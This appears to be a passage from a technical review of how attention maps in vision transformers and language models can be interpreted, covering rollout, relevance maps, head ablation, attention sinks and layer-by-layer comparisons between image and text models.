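The second premise is that much of what leaves a layer never went through its attention step. Raghu and colleagues compared the vector that the shortcut carries past a step with the vector that the step adds, by dividing the length of the first by the length of the second. This ratio is high for the CLS token in the first half of the network and for the patch tokens in the second half, so the premise matters most in those places.

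The reversal affects which attention maps are worth reading. The CLS token's map describes a small change to its vector in early layers and a larger one in late layers. For patch tokens, the late maps describe the smaller changes. Attention distance is an average over patch tokens, so in late layers it measures how far away patches get information that changes them relatively little. A small change can still matter if later layers are sensitive to it, and the ratio doesn't measure that sensitivity.

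Raghu and colleagues found that performance dropped 4% when they trained ViTs without the skip connections in a middle layer. This doesn't show how much an ordinary ViT relies on those connections, because the networks could adapt to their absence during training.

The third premise is about what an attended position contains. By the last layers, a patch of background may hold information about the object, as Vilas and colleagues' category scores showed. Attention to that patch is then weak evidence of which part of the image the information came from. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), a study of language models, found that input tokens mix heavily across layers, but that the input word a token started from could still usually be identified, though less often in later layers.

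The second and third premises partly conflict, because the more information bypasses attention, the less the tokens mix and the better each one still represents its own patch. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that BERT mixes its tokens less than earlier work had suggested, once the analysis includes the residual stream and layer normalisation. In Raghu and colleagues' ViT, too, most last-layer patch tokens still resembled their own part of the image more than any other. Since the degree of mixing can vary, it has to be measured in each model.

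### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about attention maps began with language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention step.

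For the first property, they compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with the change in the output when they removed that word. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation with the gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and category. For film reviews it was 0.37.

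They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of each network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. The researchers also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found them. For one negative film review, the original attention focused on the word "waste" and the alternative on "was", but the prediction was the same. In a task of detecting diabetes from medical records, however, changing the weights usually did change the output when the model predicted diabetes, perhaps because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

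Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but raised two objections to the alternative weights:

- The network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives.
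- The existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. A classifier with two categories reduces perhaps 179 words to a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed several tests, one of which replaced learned attention with equal weights for all words. On two sets of news texts, this made almost no difference to F1, a score that combines precision and recall (0.964 versus 0.960 on one set). They concluded that such tasks can't settle the question, because the model hardly needs attention to solve them.

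They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, by minimising

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and αₐ are the new model's predictions and attention weights, and ŷ_b and α_b are the original's. TVD measures the difference between the predictions and KL the difference between the attention weights. The number λ controls how strongly the training favours different attention.

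To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, the researchers used them to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Short film comments | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
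| Original model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On film reviews, the model trained to attend differently was as accurate as the original (0.905 versus 0.902), but its attention weights were much less useful to the simple network. The original attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though a model can predict equally well with different ones.

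The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They accept that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation. An attention map has to be faithful to show what a layer uses, so Jain and Wallace's doubts apply here even if attention maps are useful in other ways.

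Neither paper tested transformers, but one of Jain and Wallace's comparisons is relevant to the third premise. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately before attention, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suggest that attention is harder to interpret in the recurrent network because each word's vector already contains information from other words. Every ViT layer after the first likewise receives patch vectors that already contain information from other patches.

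Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also manipulated the weights of trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention predicts importance, but only noisily. Some relationship is expected because a weight controls how much of a token's value enters the output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses this argument to explain why attention from generated words to an image region can help predict the effect of removing that region. For ViTs, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) measures the influence of patches by discarding their tokens, and recommends treating attention maps only as qualitative pictures. Many researchers still use attention weights to debug and analyse models, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026).

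### Attention rollout

If later layers read mixed tokens, one remedy is to trace the mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this, called attention rollout. They average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer to obtain W and account for the residual stream by adding the identity matrix I, which represents each token keeping its own content:

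A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

They then multiply the matrices of successive layers:

Ãₗ = Aₗ Ãₗ₋₁, with Ã₁ = A₁

The CLS token's row of Ãₗ estimates how much of its content after layer l came from each input token.

Suppose the input is only a beak patch, a sky patch and the CLS token. In layer 1, the sky patch gives 80% of its attention to the beak and 10% each to itself and the CLS token. The beak and the CLS token each give 80% to themselves and 10% to each of the other two tokens. In layer 2, the CLS token gives 80% to the sky patch and 10% each to the beak and itself. The table adds up every path from the CLS token back to the two patches, using the adjusted weights in A.

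| Token on the path after layer 1 | CLS token's weight for it in layer 2 | Its layer-1 weight for beak | Product | Its layer-1 weight for sky | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Beak | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Sky | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.55 | 0.220 |
| Total | | | 0.233 | | 0.250 |

In layer 2's attention map, the sky has eight times as much weight as the beak. In the rollout, their weights are almost equal because the sky patch already contained much of the beak's content before layer 2. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through a similar sum over paths for three words.

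Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these effects and the CLS token's attention, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
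|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The plain attention weights work well only in layer 1, where the tokens have not yet mixed. In the last layer, rollout works much better than the plain weights, but no better than the plain weights do in layer 1. Its advantage nearly disappeared in a larger language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the plain weights in the last layer.

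Rollout addresses the third premise but only partly the second, because it assumes that every token keeps half of its content in every layer. Raghu and colleagues' ratios show that this share varies with the layer and the type of token. If the sky patch in the example kept three quarters of its content in layer 1, the beak's total would fall to 0.15 and the sky's would rise to 0.34. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward steps and the size of the values. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because of these simplifications.

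They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer (0.70), but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it impractical for most images.

### Maps for a particular category

Rollout gives the same map whichever category one asks about. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, it can't show which patches support "dog" and which support "cat". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep the multiplication across layers but replace the attention weights with scores for a chosen category:

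1. They start with a relevance of 1 for the category and pass it backwards through the network. Each step divides the relevance among its inputs according to their contributions, with a correction that keeps the total at 1 through the shortcuts and attention steps.
2. They compute the gradient of the category's score with respect to every attention weight, which shows whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the score.
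3. They multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient and set negative products to zero. They then average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
4. They multiply the resulting matrices across layers and take the CLS token's row as the map.

For each layer, the third step gives

Ā = I + meanₕ (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ∇A contains the gradients, R the relevance scores and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The superscript plus sign means that only positive products count, and the mean is over the heads.

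Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on a ViT-B/16 by masking 10% to 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. If a map is faithful, masking its highest-ranked pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and masking them last should lower it slowly. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve over the whole masking range, and the maps' overlap with hand-drawn object outlines.

| Method | Highest-ranked pixels masked first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
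|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0% |
| The same, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9% |

The new method was best on all three measures, although its lead over rollout was small when the lowest-ranked pixels were masked first. In the last row, the method works nearly as well without multiplying across layers, so most of its gain over plain attention comes from the relevance and gradients. Masked photographs look unlike anything in the training data, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the masking itself. Chefer and colleagues later extended the method to models that combine images and text, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes.

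Researchers still used rollout in 2026, despite these results. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the last layers of the image encoder in Gemma 3, a Google model that processes images and text. It used only the heads with the lowest entropy, treating them as the most focused. But a head can also have low entropy because it attends to a single storage patch, so this choice might favour heads that pass on little information. *CoME-VL* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used rollout pictures to argue that DINOv3 captures whole objects, while SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, increasingly highlights their most distinctive parts.

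Rollout and the method from Chefer and colleagues both estimate which parts of an image matter for the final output. Neither shows how the output would change without a particular layer's attention, because finding that out requires changing the attention.

### Removing local heads

Ablation means removing or replacing a component to see what the model loses. Researchers have used it for longer on language models than on ViTs. Most of the ViT experiments described so far removed only one head at a time, which can make a head look unimportant when another head does the same job.

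*Beyond Head Importance*, by Yi Yang, Siyuan Liu and Bingbing Nie, instead reports removing large groups of heads from video transformers. The main experiments used V-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. It has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in total. Each token represents a small block of the video, and the tokens form a 14×14 grid at each time step, so attention has a distance in both space and time.

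To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with the average of that output over all training videos and positions. This removes the head's information about a particular video but keeps any constant vector it adds. Setting the output to zero would also remove the constant, which is mainly what some ViT heads add.

The main task was to recognise ten kinds of action, such as throwing, folding and pouring. After each change, the researchers kept the V-JEPA network frozen and trained a new linear probe on its features. They estimated the importance of each head h by removing a random quarter of all heads, 3,000 times:

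I(h) = average loss of accuracy over the trials in which h was among the removed heads

They then removed three different sets of 96 heads, a quarter of the total:

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lowest importance | +3.9 |
| Highest importance | −34.3 |
| Shortest spatial attention distance | −43.6 |

Removing the most local heads did more damage than removing the heads ranked most important. This could happen if some heads can replace each other. Suppose two heads do the same job, and the model loses 8 points only if both are removed. When a random quarter of the heads is removed and includes one of them, it also includes the other only about a quarter of the time, so the job adds just 2 points to each head's importance. Two heads with separate jobs worth 3 points each would rank higher, but removing both would lower the score by only 6 points.

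A head's importance had little overall correspondence with its attention distance, so the two sets did not simply contain the same heads. However, the comparison didn't match the sets by layer. Short attention distances were most common in the middle layers, and removing many heads from the same few layers may do more damage than removing heads spread across the network.

In two of three other video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, removing the most local quarter again lowered action recognition accuracy more than removing the quarter ranked most important. In the third, the original VideoMAE, the two removals lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

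### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

A large loss shows that the model depends on these heads, but not whether their attention has to vary with the video. To test this, the researchers gave each removed head a fixed attention pattern. They averaged the head's attention over the training videos, and then over all pairs of tokens separated by the same shift in space and time, which produced a kernel with one weight for each shift. The head still uses the values from the current video, so only its attention weights are fixed.

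| Heads | Loss when removed | Share recovered with fixed kernels | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most spatially local quarter | 43.6 points | 56% | about 19 points |
| Highest-importance quarter | 34.3 points | 27% | about 25 points |

For the quarter of heads with the shortest temporal distances, fixed kernels recovered 75% of the loss.

These kernels closely resemble the aligned averages that Walmer and colleagues used to find offset heads. Putting such averages back into the network restored more than half of what it had lost, so for many local heads, an average attention map shows much of what the layer uses. The rest of the loss may come from attention that depends on the video's content, or from patterns that vary between positions, since the kernel averages over both.

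The result also fits Cordonnier and colleagues' proof that heads with fixed shifts can reproduce a convolution. But this experiment tests what a trained network needs, which the proof does not address.

Attention patterns were much less informative about which individual heads mattered. The researchers tried to predict each head's importance from up to ten properties, including its attention distances, the length of its output and its layer. In V-JEPA, the rank correlation between predicted and actual importance was about 0.28. Heads with short attention distances tended to be more important, with many exceptions.

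This is partly because a head's effect depends on what happens after attention. Just after the attention step, the change in the tokens caused by removing a head was almost uncorrelated with the head's importance rank (−0.05). After the feed-forward step of the same layer, the correlation was somewhat stronger (−0.21, where the negative sign means that larger changes went with more important heads). In some layers, switching off the feed-forward step considerably changed which heads were most important. An attention map can't show this dependence, even if it accounts for the size of the values.

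### Short steps that reach far

As mentioned earlier, the same study compared V-JEPA using only the more local half of its heads with V-JEPA using only the more global half. This comparison shows how local heads can contribute to a global representation. The researchers changed the input token at the centre of the grid by 2% of its length and measured how much the tokens changed in every layer. They averaged the results over four directions of change and clips from 174 videos.

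They measured long-range effects on the 52 tokens on the grid's border at the same time step. These tokens responded more strongly with global heads in the early layers, but with local heads in the deeper ones. By the last layer, the change had also spread to other time steps, although most of the spatially local heads had short temporal distances too.

The change can reach the border through a chain of short steps. The border is at most seven patches from the centre, so even at one patch per layer, information could arrive within 7 of the 24 layers. This doesn't explain why the effect there is stronger than with global heads, and the study doesn't trace the signal's paths. A strong response also doesn't mean that the tokens receive information useful for a task.

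The evidence has other limits. All four models process video, where neighbouring time steps are often nearly identical, which could make local attention more useful than it is in single photographs. The fixed-kernel and long-range tests cover only V-JEPA. The action task used 1,000 videos, 280 of them for testing, so the difference between losses of 43.6 and 34.3 points corresponds to 26 videos. Accuracy also depends on what a linear probe can read from the features, so information that remains in a form the probe can't use counts as lost.

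Despite these limits, the results give a clear reason not to treat attention distance as a measure of a layer's reach. In V-JEPA, the version whose heads were more local had the stronger long-range effect in the deeper layers, so ranking the two versions by attention distance would give the wrong order. Late layers therefore don't need global heads to hold information from the whole image. To measure reach, researchers have to follow a signal through the network, as in this experiment or in the effective receptive fields described earlier.

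## What carries over to language models

Researchers measured attention layer by layer in language models before the vision transformer existed. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), and Vig and Belinkov examined GPT-2, which predicts the next token of a text, in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019). In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues calculated attention distance for images, a measure close to one that Vig and Belinkov had already used for words. Attention rollout and the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions also began in work on text.

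Methods have since moved from image models to language models too. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Jeon and Ham, 2026) proposes a text version of guidance, a technique that first became popular for steering image generators. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a single tool for plotting the queries and keys of BERT, GPT-2 and ViTs.

### Attention by depth in BERT and GPT-2

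BERT processes a whole passage at once and learns by predicting hidden words. The version that Clark and colleagues studied has 12 layers with 12 heads each, like ViT-B/16. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, which in text are words or parts of words.

Some heads in the lowest layers spread their attention very broadly, typically giving no single word more than 10% of it. The output of such a head is roughly an average over the passage. Nine other heads gave more than half of their attention to an adjacent token, four to the previous token and five to the next. Six of these nine were in the first four layers. They are the text equivalent of the offset heads that Walmer and colleagues described three years later.

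A few heads tracked grammatical relations. In one layer 8 head, a determiner such as "the" attended most to its noun in 94.3% of cases, while always choosing the next word would have been right in 51.7%. In the last layer, the CLS token attended broadly, with the same entropy as even attention over about 49 tokens. BERT uses this token in training to judge whether two passages belong together, which may be why it collects information from the whole input.

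Vig and Belinkov measured distance in GPT-2 small, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia:

D = Σ αᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to the earlier token j. Both sums run over all pairs of tokens in all sentences, except that they leave out attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of the total.

Vig and Belinkov's formula handles the missing weight differently from the ViT version, which renormalises each patch's weights first. Suppose one token gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to a token ten places back, while another gives 10% to the first token and 90% to its neighbour. The formula gives an average distance of (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) / 1 = 1.9 tokens, whereas renormalising each token's weights first would give (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5. This makes distances from the two fields hard to compare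 directly, even as a fraction of the longest possible distance.

In GPT-2, attention reached farthest in the deepest layers and least far in the third to fifth of the 12 layers. Walmer and colleagues found a dip in attention distance at nearly the same depth in ViT-B/16. GPT-2's first two layers had many high-entropy heads, which probably explains why they reached farther than the next three.

Distance also varied greatly between heads, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. The head with the longest distance (14.2 tokens) was in layer 5 and had one of the lowest entropies. It connected words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart.

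Vig and Belinkov then measured what share of attention connects words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. This share was highest in the middle layers, specifically layers 2 to 4, where attention distance was shortest. Local attention could produce much of this peak, because adjacent words have a 42% chance of being in such a relation, compared with 7% for words five tokens apart and 2% for words ten apart. The head with the highest score attended to the previous token, whatever the words were. Distance is less likely to explain Clark and colleagues' results, because they compared each head with a rule that always chooses a fixed position.

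### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting the same order of layers in text has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ViTs and language models share an architecture.
2. This architecture makes attention go from local to global with depth.
3. Attention in language models should therefore go from local to global too.

The first premise is largely true. BERT is the language model most similar to the ViT, since its tokens can attend in both directions. GPT-2 and most newer language models add a mask that stops each token from attending to later ones, but the attention formula, the feed-forward step and the residual stream are the same.

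The second premise is much weaker, because ViTs with the same architecture can have their local and global layers in different orders if they were trained differently. Since the architecture alone doesn't determine the order for images, it can't guarantee one for text.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, also found that how a model is trained matters, though they compared how useful each layer's features were, not its attention. They used the output of each layer of several language models for 32 text tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. They also probed five vision models on ImageNet. In the supervised ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. Only AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image much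 as GPT-2 predicts the next token, did best at an intermediate layer.

Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training (predicting each item from the ones before it) causes the peak in the middle layers, for both words and patches. But BERT isn't autoregressive, and its intermediate layers also beat its last one. BEiT learns from a task similar to BERT's, yet it was best at the end, so the training task can't explain every difference between the text and image results. The best layer also depends on the test. In the supervised ViT that Sanghavi probed, boundaries were easiest to read near the middle, although ImageNet categories are usually easiest to read near the end.

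The conclusion could still be true even though the second premise fails. Language models could go from local to global attention for different reasons, so answering the question requires measurements on text.

### What changes with text

Text has one dimension, so each token has fewer neighbours. A patch inside a grid touches eight others, while a token inside a sequence has one neighbour on each side. In Cordonnier and colleagues' construction, a filter three pixels wide and three high needs nine heads, but a filter three tokens wide would need only three. Distances also grow faster with the number of tokens. Attention spread evenly over the 196 patches of ViT-B/16 has an average distance of 7.3 patch widths, compared with about 65 tokens for 196 tokens in a row.

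The mask changes the distances again. Token i can attend only to itself and the i − 1 tokens before it, so even attention gives it an average distance of (i − 1)/2. Averaged over a text of n tokens, this is

D = (n − 1)/4

If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the average attention distance in a 28-token text would be 6.75 tokens, compared with 9.3 without the causal mask. Sentences in Vig and Belinkov's sample average about 28 tokens. With the mask, a token near the start of a text can't have a long attention distance in any layer, so average distances depend on the length of the text. Input length is fixed for most ViTs but varies widely in studies of language models.

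A third difference is that words carry meaning before the first layer. A patch of black and white stripes could belong to a zebra or a shirt, and the model needs information from other patches to determine which, whereas the word "zebra" already names the animal. Language models still have to resolve ambiguous words and combine the pieces of words that the tokeniser has split, but they have no exact equivalent of the progression from colours to objects.

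Words also repeat exactly. Two occurrences of "zebra" enter the model with the same vector, apart from any position information, whereas two patches of the same zebra rarely do. Attention heads in language models can therefore match identical tokens. The closest thing Yeh and colleagues report in ViTs is heads that group patches by hue or brightness. They found these by plotting each head's queries and keys together, so that points close together tend to have high attention.

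### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) studied BERT head by head. They compared each head's outputs, rather than its attention weights, for every pair of tokens by multiplying the output matrix by its transpose. They then recorded how far apart the tokens in the most similar pairs were.

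In the first layers, similar pairs occurred at almost any distance. In the middle layers they were very close together, and in the last layers they were slightly farther apart and often within one sentence. This pattern again differs from a simple move from local to global.

However, these distances don't show where the heads attend. Two distant tokens can have similar outputs because both attend to the same third token, or because a broad head gives every token nearly the same average. The broad heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT's lowest layers could therefore produce the long distances there. The researchers also note that all heads but one in the last layer had an average distance below 50 tokens. This is weak evidence of short range, because random pairs in a passage of 128 tokens are only 43 apart on average. The distributions are also concentrated at short distances, which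 is better evidence.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, took a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers. The test texts were 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. After excluding attention sinks, Oskin sorted the remaining attention by what it fell on:

| What the heads attend to | Share of attention | Range across groups of layers |
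|---|---|---|
| The token itself and nearby tokens, up to 64 back | 52.5% | 48–57% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% | 18–19% |
| Function tokens (such as commas and articles) 65 or more back | 17.3% | 13–22% |
| Repeated words, sentence starts, numbers and other special targets | 11.7% | – |

If attention were spread evenly over the 1,000 tokens before a given token, only about 6% of the weight would fall on the nearest 64. Mistral's attention is therefore strongly local overall, but it doesn't become clearly more or less local in deeper layers.

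The apparent conflict with the GPT-2 results may arise because the two studies measured attention over different distances. Vig and Belinkov's sentences averaged 28 tokens, so nearly all the distances they measured would fall into the first row of Oskin's table. Attention could widen within a sentence as depth increases while the division between near and distant text stays the same. The models also differ in size and training, and nobody has applied both measures to the same model.

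The usefulness of distant attention did change with depth in Mistral. Oskin looked for heads whose choice of an earlier word helped to predict the next token. The best ones attended to an earlier occurrence of the current word, and the token that followed it was often the right prediction. Oskin chose 16 such heads on each half of the novels, and 13 were the same both times, all in layers 15 to 22 (counted from 0). Copying from the occurrences these heads attended to improved a simple forecaster by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 points for copying from the most recent occurrence. Oskin didn't remove any of these heads, so the census doesn't show how much the model depends on them.

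Mistral also uses different information to read distant text than the DINOv2 head that Sabri and colleagues studied, in which a query selects a region by row and column. When Oskin gave all distant tokens the same position, Mistral still retrieved every code hidden in a long document. Retrieval depended instead on the wording of the question. From 32,000 tokens away, Mistral could answer about nine times in ten when the question named the hidden item, but almost never when it only described the item.

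### Local and global heads in the same layer

In language models, as in vision transformers, layer averages hide large differences between heads. Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, show that a single head's attention pattern can also change from one token to the next. They studied models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and called a head local for a token if enough of its attention, 60% in their main example, fell on the nearest 112 tokens or the first 16 in the text.

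Some heads were local more than 95% of the time, while others switched between near and distant text. The researchers could restrict up to 60% of heads to this window without lowering performance on their tests if they fixed the choice of heads, and up to 90% if they chose again for every token. A head's average attention distance may therefore reflect how it attends for only a few of the tokens it processes. Their definition also counts a head as local when it mostly attends to the first few tokens, which are often attention sinks, so some of the "local" heads may have been doing nothing.

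In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to restrict attention in whole layers or in individual heads. They limited a quarter of the attention heads in Qwen3 models to the nearest 1,024 tokens and measured how well the models found facts hidden in long texts. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.1 before the change. Restricting whole layers at regular intervals lowered the score to 72.9, and restricting randomly chosen layers lowered it to 45.9. Restricting the same share of heads, selected by a search across layers, lowered it only to 98.9.

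This is good evidence that the ability to use distant text is spread over heads in many layers. The rules for choosing layers didn't search for the best ones, though, so the difference partly reflects a better selection method. The search also made some heads local when half of all heads had to be local, but not when a larger share had to be. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute this to interactions between heads, since restricting one head can change what another needs to do.

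### Attention sinks in language models

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph in the input. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a typical passage would get less than 2% of it. Clark and colleagues considered two explanations, similar to those for high-norm patches in ViTs. Separators might store information about the passage, or a head might attend to them when its usual function doesn't apply.

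"What Does BERT Look At?" suggests that heads attend to separator tokens when their usual function doesn't apply, rather than to collect information about the passage. A token that collected such information should attend widely, but the separators gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other in the heads concerned. In one head, objects attended to their verbs, while words that weren't nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to separators had little effect on BERT's training loss. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' later finding that separators have short value vectors, which means that attending to them adds little to a head's output.

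In models with a causal mask, the first token usually has this role. It can attend only to itself, so its vector can't contain anything about the text that follows, and a head that attends to it can't retrieve stored information about the passage. High-norm patches in ViTs can attend to the whole image, and in DINOv2 they do contain information about it. The do-nothing explanation therefore carries over to text better than the storage explanation.

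Sinks in both fields can have unusually long vectors. At layer 2 of Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the first token's vector was 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first line break's was 712 times as long. On average, 60% of the model's attention went to sinks. At the layers tested, the model did worse when Oskin spread a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens than when the head's output was set to zero. Attending to a sink is therefore not equivalent to spreading attention thinly over other tokens. Oskin's definition of a sink is broad, including the first 64 positions, all line breaks and any token that takes more than 5% of a passage's attention, so some of the attention counted as going to sinks may be useful reading.

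Sinks attract the most attention at different depths in different models. In Mistral, they received 84% of attention at layer 2 but 35% to 39% at layers 0 and 13. In GPT-2, the first token received little attention in the first layers, and in BERT, separators drew the most attention in the middle layers.

Sinks can distort attention distance even more in text than in images. If the 1,000th token gives 60% of its attention to the first token, that adds about 600 tokens to its average attention distance. Researchers can usually exclude the first token from this measurement easily because its position is known, whereas high-norm patches can appear in different places in every photograph.

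### Stages of depth

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that language models process text in four stages, based on experiments with eight models. When they deleted layers or swapped adjacent ones, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training. In the first proposed stage, layers combine local information to turn tokens into representations of words in context. The second stage builds features for the task and the things mentioned in the text. In the third, which begins in the second half of the network, the vectors become more closely aligned with the vocabulary. In the fourth, the last layer removes features that interfere with the prediction.

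The first stage resembles the early local phase in many ViTs. But the stages describe what layers do to the features, and a later layer can build features about a whole text without global heads. We can't tell from the eight models whether the same stages would appear under a different training task.

Skean and colleagues looked for stages with a different measure, the entropy of the token vectors within one text. Let Z be a matrix with one row per token, and let pₖ be the k-th eigenvalue of ZZᵀ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The entropy is

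S = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

S is 0 when all tokens have the same vector, and ln n when n tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Despite its name, S does not measure how evenly a head spreads its attention.

In Pythia, an autoregressive language model, the entropy fell substantially in the middle layers. It stayed high throughout BERT and changed less with depth in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression, in which the model discards details it no longer needs.

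A sink could also cause a dip. With 2,000 tokens of length 1 and one of length 614, the long vector accounts for over 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the entropy is close to zero however varied the other tokens are. Scaling all vectors to the same length before computing the entropy would avoid this. The dip in Pythia was much stronger in the residual stream than in the outputs that the attention and feed-forward steps add to it, which is compatible with this explanation.

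The same study followed Pythia through training. The earliest layers changed little after an initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. Raghu and colleagues had similarly found that the lower layers of ViTs needed far fewer images than the higher layers to reach nearly their final features. The match is only approximate, because the Pythia study varied training time while Raghu and colleagues varied the amount of data.

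### Removing local or global heads

Jeon and Ham removed attention heads from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps using the text on both sides. The test documents contained facts about projects, such as their codenames and who approved them, and a sentence in the middle had some of these facts missing. They varied the distance between the gap and the evidence needed to fill it, and put unrelated facts in between.

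They ranked the heads in each layer by attention distance, then set the outputs of either the most global quarter or the most local quarter to zero. Removing the global heads lowered accuracy much more than removing the local ones, and the difference was larger the farther away the evidence was. In video, however, *Beyond Head Importance* found that removing the most local heads was especially damaging.

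Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this conflict. Jeon and Ham deliberately placed evidence far away so that the model had to use distant text, but an action such as pouring can often be recognised from patches and moments that are close together. The widening gap supports this explanation, but it doesn't show that local heads would matter more if the evidence were nearby.

The methods also differ:

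- Jeon and Ham chose heads separately within each layer, while the video study ranked all heads together.
- Jeon and Ham set the outputs to zero, while the video study replaced them with their averages.
- LLaDA had to answer without further training, while the video study trained a new probe after each removal.

Diffusion models may also depend on global heads more than other language models do. In the early steps, many tokens near a gap are still hidden, so the model may have only distant text to use. Jeon and Ham strengthened the part of the global heads' output that local heads could not reproduce. LLaDA's score on one set of long-text tasks rose from 26.2 to 29.5. Llama-3.2-3B, an autoregressive model, scored 21.9 at best on another long-text test, compared with 21.8 without the change. The LLaDA result therefore can't be generalized to all language models.

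### Vision findings and their counterparts in text

In the table, a strong match means researchers have found closely similar behaviour in at least two language models. A partial match means the evidence comes from only one model, relies on a different measure or is mixed.

| Finding in vision | Closest counterpart in text | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The first layers of many ViTs contain global as well as local heads. | BERT and GPT-2 have broad heads in their first layers, alongside heads that attend to one nearby token. | Strong |
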